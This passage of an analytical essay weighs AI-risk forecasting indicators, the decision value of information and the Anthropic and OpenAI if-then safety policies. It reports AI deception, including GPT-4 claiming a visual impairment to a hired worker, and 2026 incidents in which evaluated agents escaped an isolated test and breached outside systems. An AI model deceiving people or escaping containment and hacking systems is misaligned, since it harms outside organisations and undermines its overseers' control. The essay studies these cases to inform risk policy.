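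| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | Not met | No publicly known case clearly reaches a threshold |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | 2030 | Not met | Needs a finding that covers copying, resources and shutdown |

**Revenue.** For this question to resolve yes, one of four named market research firms must report that deep-learning revenue at least doubled over each two-year period from 2023 to 2030. That requires growth of about 41% a year, or elevenfold over the seven years. Some companies are growing much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. But the outcome depends on how the four firms define and estimate the whole market, and one slow period would resolve the question no. It is also unclear whether the two-year periods overlap, since seven years don't divide evenly into them.

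**Purchasing.** This indicator resolves positively if any of three conditions is met. The first is that an executive of a large goods-producing or retail company says AI performs at least 40% of its purchasing autonomously. The second is that a survey of chief executives finds that S&P 500 companies complete 10% of their purchasing this way on average. The third is that products "designed to autonomously make complex, novel purchasing decisions" reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users. AI assistants that can shop for users have been available since 2025, as part of services with many millions of users. But most of those users don't shop with them, and the assistants were designed for other tasks too, so it is unclear whether they meet the third condition. The first condition is even looser, because an exaggerated claim would satisfy it. Retailers have used software to reorder stock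 for years, and an executive who called that software AI might already have met the condition.

The **deception** question can also resolve yes in three ways. The easiest requires only that a top lab publicly report "deceptive" behaviour, or something equivalent, by a state-of-the-art system it created. On a literal reading, OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 meets this condition, because it reports that a monitor flagged a small fraction of the model's answers as deceptive.

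The indicator may even have been met before anyone forecast it. In March 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had a visual impairment, to avoid admitting that it was a machine. Four months later, the superforecasters gave the indicator a 32% chance. Either they didn't know about the test or, more likely, they had something worse in mind. In that case, we shouldn't expect the test to make them triple their estimates of extinction risk, even though their average conditional forecast implied that they would if the indicator were met.

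The incidents of 2026 were closer to what the question's author probably imagined. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and METR described the incident in separate reports in August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents.

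These events bear on the other two ways the deception question could resolve yes. One requires an official inquiry to report that the AI acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers, and passive concealment counts. The other requires $10,000 of damage and a panel's verdict that the system was hiding its plan. The damage was presumably large enough, but no such panel has convened. The easiest condition is already satisfied, so these two matter only to someone who wants to know whether the yes is a reason to worry.

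The summary of the power-seeking question lists hacking and infiltrating key systems among the behaviours that count, and agents did both in 2026. The question also requires the developers to then try to disable or destroy an AI "costing >$5M". OpenAI stopped the agents and paused some training. This could be seen as disabling an AI that cost far more than $5 million to build, or as interrupting some copies while keeping the model. It is therefore unclear whether the question, which has a deadline of 2050, resolved in 2026.

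None of the five thresholds for administrative disempowerment appears to have been reached. The internet access threshold would be the easiest to meet on a technicality, because it covers restrictions on "parts or functions" of the internet as well as all of it. If a country required social media companies to use age-estimating software to keep children out, and children made up more than a tenth of the population, the threshold might be met after three months. Most forecasters would probably object to counting this, because the software would be enforcing a decision that people had made.

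METR's investigation showed that agents could coordinate and break into systems outside their test. A yes on the evaluator question would also require findings on copying, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI contained the agents in July. The median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, and the incident is still relevant to that forecast because it makes some of the required abilities more plausible.

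Scoring the forecasters takes so many judgment calls that a scorer could make either group look better. Counting the deception question as a yes favours the experts, who gave it 66%. If administrative disempowerment hasn't happened by 2030, the superforecasters' 16% will look better than the experts' 37%. A single incident can also bear on several questions. The July break-in is relevant to deception, power-seeking and the evaluator question, so a forecaster who raised her estimate once for each would be counting the same event three times.

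### How much movement is too much?

It is hard to judge from one event whether a forecaster updates sensibly, because nobody knows how large the update should be. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin describe a test that uses a series of estimates from the same person. It doesn't require knowing the right answer or waiting until 2100.

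They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at either end. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked:

Expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

This follows from the averaging rule. Her future estimates average to today's, so the average of their squares exceeds the square of today's estimate by exactly the average squared change. Uncertainty is p minus p², so it falls by the same amount on average. The forecaster who starts at 3% and will go to 12% or 2% can serve as a check:

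- Expected movement: 10% × 0.09² + 90% × 0.01² = 0.0009
- Uncertainty today: 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291
- Expected uncertainty afterwards: 10% × 0.1056 + 90% × 0.0196 = 0.0282
- Expected fall in uncertainty: 0.0291 − 0.0282 = 0.0009

A forecaster is probably reacting to noise if she keeps changing her mind without becoming surer, and probably claiming more certainty than her evidence supports if she becomes very sure while barely changing her estimate. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to people forecasting world politics and found that they changed their estimates too much for the certainty they gained.

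Under the rule, a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 25% has an uncertainty of 0.1875, and her expected movement from now until she learns the answer can't exceed that. Each change of five percentage points adds 0.0025 to her movement. If she moves five points up or down every month, she will reach the limit in 75 months, or a little over six years. If she is then still near 25%, most of those changes were probably unwarranted. AIRO's weekly forecasts could fail in the same way. An estimate of 6% for 2050 that shifted by one point every week would reach its limit in about 11 years.

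The allowance is an average, so one person can exceed it through bad luck, and people who follow the same news tend to exceed it together. It also barely constrains sceptics. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.4% has quadrupled their estimate but used less than 1% of their allowance, because the change is so small when squared.

The coherence limit works better for small probabilities. It applies even when the event is a rise in the forecaster's own estimate, so a coherent forecaster has at most a 25% chance of ever seeing her estimate quadruple. Of the seven superforecasters who took part in both surveys for *Conditional Trees*, two saw theirs quadruple within a year. Seven people are too few to show that anyone overreacted, but two in seven is already slightly more than the 25% that the limit allows, on average, for the whole period to 2100. FRI's monthly panel has hundreds of members, and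 asking them the same risk question at regular intervals would give a much better test well before 2030.

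## When an indicator is worth acting on

In 2030, a forecaster who updates sensibly will have a better estimate of the risk than she has today, but she may have no use for it. An indicator's *decision value* is how much better her choices should turn out, on average, because she learns the indicator's result before choosing. If no result would change any of her choices, the decision value is zero, even if the result would greatly reduce her uncertainty.

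Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, developed this idea in 1966 under the name "information value theory". *The Value of Information in War* gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella before a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin her $500 suit. Going without an umbrella costs her $50 on average, so she should buy one if it costs $20. A perfect forecast would be worth $18 to her, since nine times out of ten it would save her the $20. A forecast that could only move the chance of rain to 5% or 15% would be worth nothing, because her average loss without an umbrella would be $25 or $75, and she would buy one either way.

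### One indicator, several decisions

Suppose a government puts the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster at 5%. An indicator has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate rises to 13%, and otherwise it falls to 3%. The indicator's POM, the share of uncertainty it is expected to remove, is about 7%, nearly twice the highest average for any 2030 question in *Conditional Trees*.

The government could also buy a precaution that is certain to prevent the disaster. The example assumes that the net benefit of buying it is proportional to how far the risk estimate is above a threshold:

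Net benefit = loss prevented × (risk estimate − threshold)

The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the loss is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If it costs $8 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, that threshold is 8%, so the government shouldn't buy it at today's probability of 5%. If the indicator's result is yes, the government would spend $8 billion to avoid an average loss of $13 billion, a gain of $5 billion. The chance of a yes is 20%, and the government would do nothing after a no, so the indicator is worth 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion.

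A government that knew for certain whether the disaster was coming would buy the precaution only when it was needed. It would gain $92 billion 5% of the time, or $4.6 billion on average. The indicator therefore provides about 22% of the decision value of perfect information. For precautions with other costs, the result can be very different:

| Cost of precaution | Buy today? | Buy after a yes? | Buy after a no? | Decision value | Share of perfect information |
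|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| $4 billion | Yes | Yes | No | $0.8 billion | 21% |
| $5 billion | Either | Yes | No | $1.6 billion | 34% |
| $8 billion | No | Yes | No | $1 billion | 22% |
| $15 billion | No | No | No | 0 | 0% |

The POM is the same in every row. The decision value is highest when the threshold equals the present estimate, where it is half the expected absolute change (3.2 percentage points) multiplied by the loss. This product is a quick upper limit on the decision value for any choice of this kind.

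Ranking indicators by POM can therefore give the wrong order for a particular decision. A second indicator might have only a 2% chance of coming true, but raise the estimate to 50% if it did and lower it to 4.1% if it didn't. Its POM would be about 9%, close to that of the first. It would be worth $0.7 billion in deciding on the $15 billion precaution, for which the first indicator is worth nothing. For the $4 billion precaution, the first is worth $0.8 billion and the second would be worth nothing, because even an estimate of 4.1% justifies the purchase.

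Few real precautions are certain to work. One that prevented only a tenth of the danger would have a threshold ten times as high as one that prevented all of it. People also disagree about how much preventing human extinction is worth. Someone who would give up almost anything to prevent it has a very low threshold for any precaution that works, so few indicators could lower her estimate of the risk enough to change her decision to take one.

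Many choices are also about how much to do. If each extra unit of protection costs more than the last, a small update may justify spending slightly more or less, and crossing a particular threshold matters less. In a simple version of this case, where total cost rises with the square of the effort, the first indicator provides about 3% of the decision value of perfect information, well below the best rows in the table.

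### An answer in 2030 for a decision in 2027

Now suppose the government has to decide on the $8 billion precaution by the end of 2027 and can't revisit it later. If the indicator can't resolve until the end of 2030, it is worthless for this decision.

Some questions can resolve early, though. If the indicator is whether an event will happen by 2030, and the event has a 20% chance of happening by then and a 10% chance of happening before the end of 2027, the government has a 10% chance of seeing it in time. The indicator then keeps half its value, or $0.5 billion.

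This doesn't help with the $4 billion precaution, which the government would buy today and forgo only if the indicator's answer were no. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it may still happen later, so the estimate falls only to 4.1%. The government will still buy the precaution, so the indicator no longer has any value for this decision.

It therefore helps to know which answer can come early. The administrative disempowerment question can be resolved early only as a yes, while the question about deep-learning revenue can be resolved early only as a no, because one slow period settles it.

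The indicator also has to resolve early enough to leave time to act. Suppose a precaution bought after it resolves would start too late to prevent a quarter of the expected harm. After a yes, the government would spend $8 billion to save $9.75 billion, and the indicator's value would fall from $1 billion to $0.35 billion. If the delay removed two-fifths of the protection, the indicator would be worth nothing. Drafting rules or training inspectors beforehand can preserve some of this value by making the response faster.

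Some indicators resolve only after the harm has happened. The question about AI killing a million people was the most informative one for the superforecasters, but if it resolved yes, governments could then only try to prevent a second disaster.

### The cost of an answer, and of a wrong one

Following a public forecasting question takes almost no time or money, but some questions can only be answered by an experiment. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes the options for testing whether an AI model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The most direct test would be to give novices equipment and an AI model, give a control group only the equipment, and compare how often each group succeeds. Nobody could run that test, since it would involve making and releasing real weapons.

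A laboratory study with a harmless substitute is possible, but slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the AI, see which steps the novices need help with, and turn the conversations into quicker tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than advising on a whole project, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may be safe too.

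By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but they weren't enough to show that it was high. It supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer deciding whether to release a model may therefore have to choose between quick tests that provide little evidence about its risk and a longer study that finishes too late to inform the decision.

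A badly worded question can also destroy an indicator's value. Suppose the event has a 20% chance, as before, but the question resolves wrongly one time in ten, whether or not the event happens. For a government that relies on the official answer, a yes raises the estimate to only 9.9%, and the indicator's value for the $8 billion precaution falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. If the question resolves wrongly one time in five, the value is zero. The deception question from *Conditional Trees* could easily resolve wrongly, because one loosely worded company report could satisfy it.

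### Deciding on the response in advance

Even a timely, accurate answer is useless if nobody acts on it. Karnofsky's *if-then commitments* are meant to prevent this. A developer or regulator commits to requiring certain protections if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying development or release if those protections aren't ready.

Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers a response a *tripwire*. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model had this ability, its developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it couldn't meet both conditions, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it. Because tests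 are imperfect, Karnofsky suggests starting the response when a model seems close to the tripwire.

Promising in advance how to respond to a result is more useful when the people who will decide later may have a strong motive to explain the result away, as a company with a profitable model ready for release would. A decision-maker whose aims never changed would gain little from the promise, since she could wait for the result and then choose well. The promise also gives engineers a reason to start building protections before anyone needs them.

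Karnofsky thinks these commitments could appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect strong protections soon, and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. This works if they disagree only about when the capability will arrive. But the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration would have raised their estimate of the risk only to 1% after evaluators found dangerous abilities, and might still think an expensive response unjustified once a model had crossed the tripwire. A worried person whose estimate is already above the threshold would prefer to have the protections now.

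The wording of a tripwire also matters. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes imagining the commitments people might have written in 2020. One of the triggers is AI that "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The post argues that models have now met, or nearly met, all of these triggers, so companies should pause. Triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and someone writing in 2020 might have set a stricter test. Still, people may get used to each new capability as it arrives, and an early written commitment would at least make that visible.

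Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Two events in 2026 show how much these promises constrain the companies.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An internal group makes recommendations, and the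 company's leaders decide.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not reach a firm finding for another three and a half weeks, so pausing when it did left the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommends.

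OpenAI's response delayed training and used substantial computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. The company estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

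The threshold wasn't responsible for all of this, since OpenAI connects the two-week pause with its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The restrictions specific to Astra are better evidence that the threshold mattered, because the company imposed them when it concluded that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it was the company's first. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

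This didn't necessarily break the rule, which requires adequate safeguards, not a fixed delay. But OpenAI decided both that Astra had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were adequate. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol tried to attack planted targets 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the 2025 framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would be enough. A critic had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was unclear how much assurance the company would require for the lower level, called High.

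So the threshold did affect OpenAI's actions, apparently at considerable cost. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have held Astra back for a year if the safeguards had taken that long to build.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, before reaching the levels that would have tested it most.

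The old policy had already had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic activated protections known as ASL-3, which include software that blocks dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. It did this as a precaution, though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It says it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost, and it has kept the protections under the new policy.

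The next levels would have been much harder. They might have required defences against the most capable governments, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

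Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, while no competitor is close to having one and Anthropic can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't. A dangerous capability is no longer enough to trigger a pause, so anyone forecasting Anthropic's response also has to forecast what its competitors will do.

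Another weakness of the old pledge was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund describe the company's concern that doing so would have meant expensive protections or a pause. That incentive can weaken an indicator even if nobody lies. Suppose the event in the worked example were a capability threshold, and the developer announced only half of the real crossings. The chance of a yes would fall to 10%, and the indicator would lose half its value for the decision about the $8 billion precaution. A no would also be less reassuring, because it would leave the estimate at 4.1%.

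People disagree about whether the pledge ever bound the company. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. Another commenter objected that a company that can change its commitment at any time hasn't committed to pausing. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The first version of this clause covered only extreme emergencies, and the second was much broader.

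Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, replied that his earlier writing had included such escape clauses and had treated company promises as a route to regulation. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on protections, which required only that falling short be embarrassing. The ASL-3 protections support this account. But embarrassment probably restrains a company least when a pause would be most expensive, and the company can reduce the embarrassment by changing the policy first. Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

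Even some critics thought Anthropic was right to be open about the change. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Williams and Freund reach a similar view, though they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Anyone who shares that doubt should give the old pledge less credit for making the thresholds useful and count its removal as a smaller loss.

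### Deciding now or watching

If companies may not respond even when an indicator resolves yes, and the answer will probably change estimates only a little, there is a case for deciding now on present estimates. The expected updates reported earlier support this view. The experts' best 2030 indicator might move someone whose estimate is 17% only to 21% or 13%. Unless her threshold for taking some precaution lies between those figures, the answer won't change her decision. While she waits, she goes without protection that might already be worthwhile, and other people can use the missing answer as an excuse for delay.

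People who work on AI safety have had a version of this dispute. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that, about three years earlier, some people had wanted to persuade governments that AI progress was already too fast. Others had preferred to develop tests and conditional commitments, which the commenter thought had received most of the field's resources. Another participant agreed that the commenter's view of these policies had aged better than their own. Karnofsky drew a different lesson because, although governments had shown less interest than he had hoped in slowing AI when necessary, he had seen even less interest in slowing it immediately. The failure of tests and conditional commitments therefore doesn't show that pushing for an immediate slowdown would have worked.

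Indicators are worth watching because a rare answer can change an estimate a great deal. The superforecaster with a POM of 25%, for example, would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% after an event they gave a 0.5% chance. Suppose this person advises a government that could spend $5 billion to prevent a $100 billion disaster. At 0.1%, the precaution would cost far more than it is worth, but at 10%, it would be worth $5 billion more than it costs. The indicator is therefore worth $25 million, about a quarter of the value of perfect information. If the person had overestimated the chance of the event tenfold, the indicator would still be worth $2.5 million, far more than it costs to check a forecasting question a few times a year.

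It would not justify a $50 million monitoring programme, though. The calculation assumes that the government would spend the $5 billion if the answer were yes, and that the event would come early enough for the precaution to work.

These arguments mostly apply to different precautions. A government should buy a precaution now if it would still be worth buying after the most reassuring evidence the government could plausibly get. Other precautions are too expensive now, and only a large increase in the estimated risk would justify them. Rare warning signs therefore matter more for these precautions than their small effect on the average forecast suggests. Preparing to take them may still be worthwhile now, because an indicator can lose most of its value if the response starts late.

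### Choosing a watch list

Someone who wants a short list of indicators to follow could choose them like this:

1. Write down the decisions first, with who will make each one, the latest date on which acting would still help, and a rough estimate of how high the risk would have to be to justify it.
2. Make the decisions that no plausible answer would change, and take them off the list.
3. For each remaining decision, look for indicators whose two answers would put the risk estimate on opposite sides of the threshold. Ask several people for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), check that the numbers are coherent, and see whether the indicator still qualifies if P(c) is wrong by a factor of ten.
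4. Drop any indicator whose useful answer can't arrive before the latest date for acting. Check the yes and the no separately.
5. Try to satisfy the resolution criteria with a harmless event, then try to imagine a dangerous one that they would miss. If the person who reports the answer would lose money or face restrictions after a yes, find someone else to check it.
6. If two indicators would probably come true because of the same event, keep the one that resolves sooner or has the clearer wording.
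7. Compare the decision value with the cost of getting the answer. Keep cheap indicators of rare but extreme events, even if their POM is low, and demand much more from anything that needs its own experiment.
8. Write down what should happen after each answer, who has the authority to do it, and who would have to agree before anyone could change the plan.
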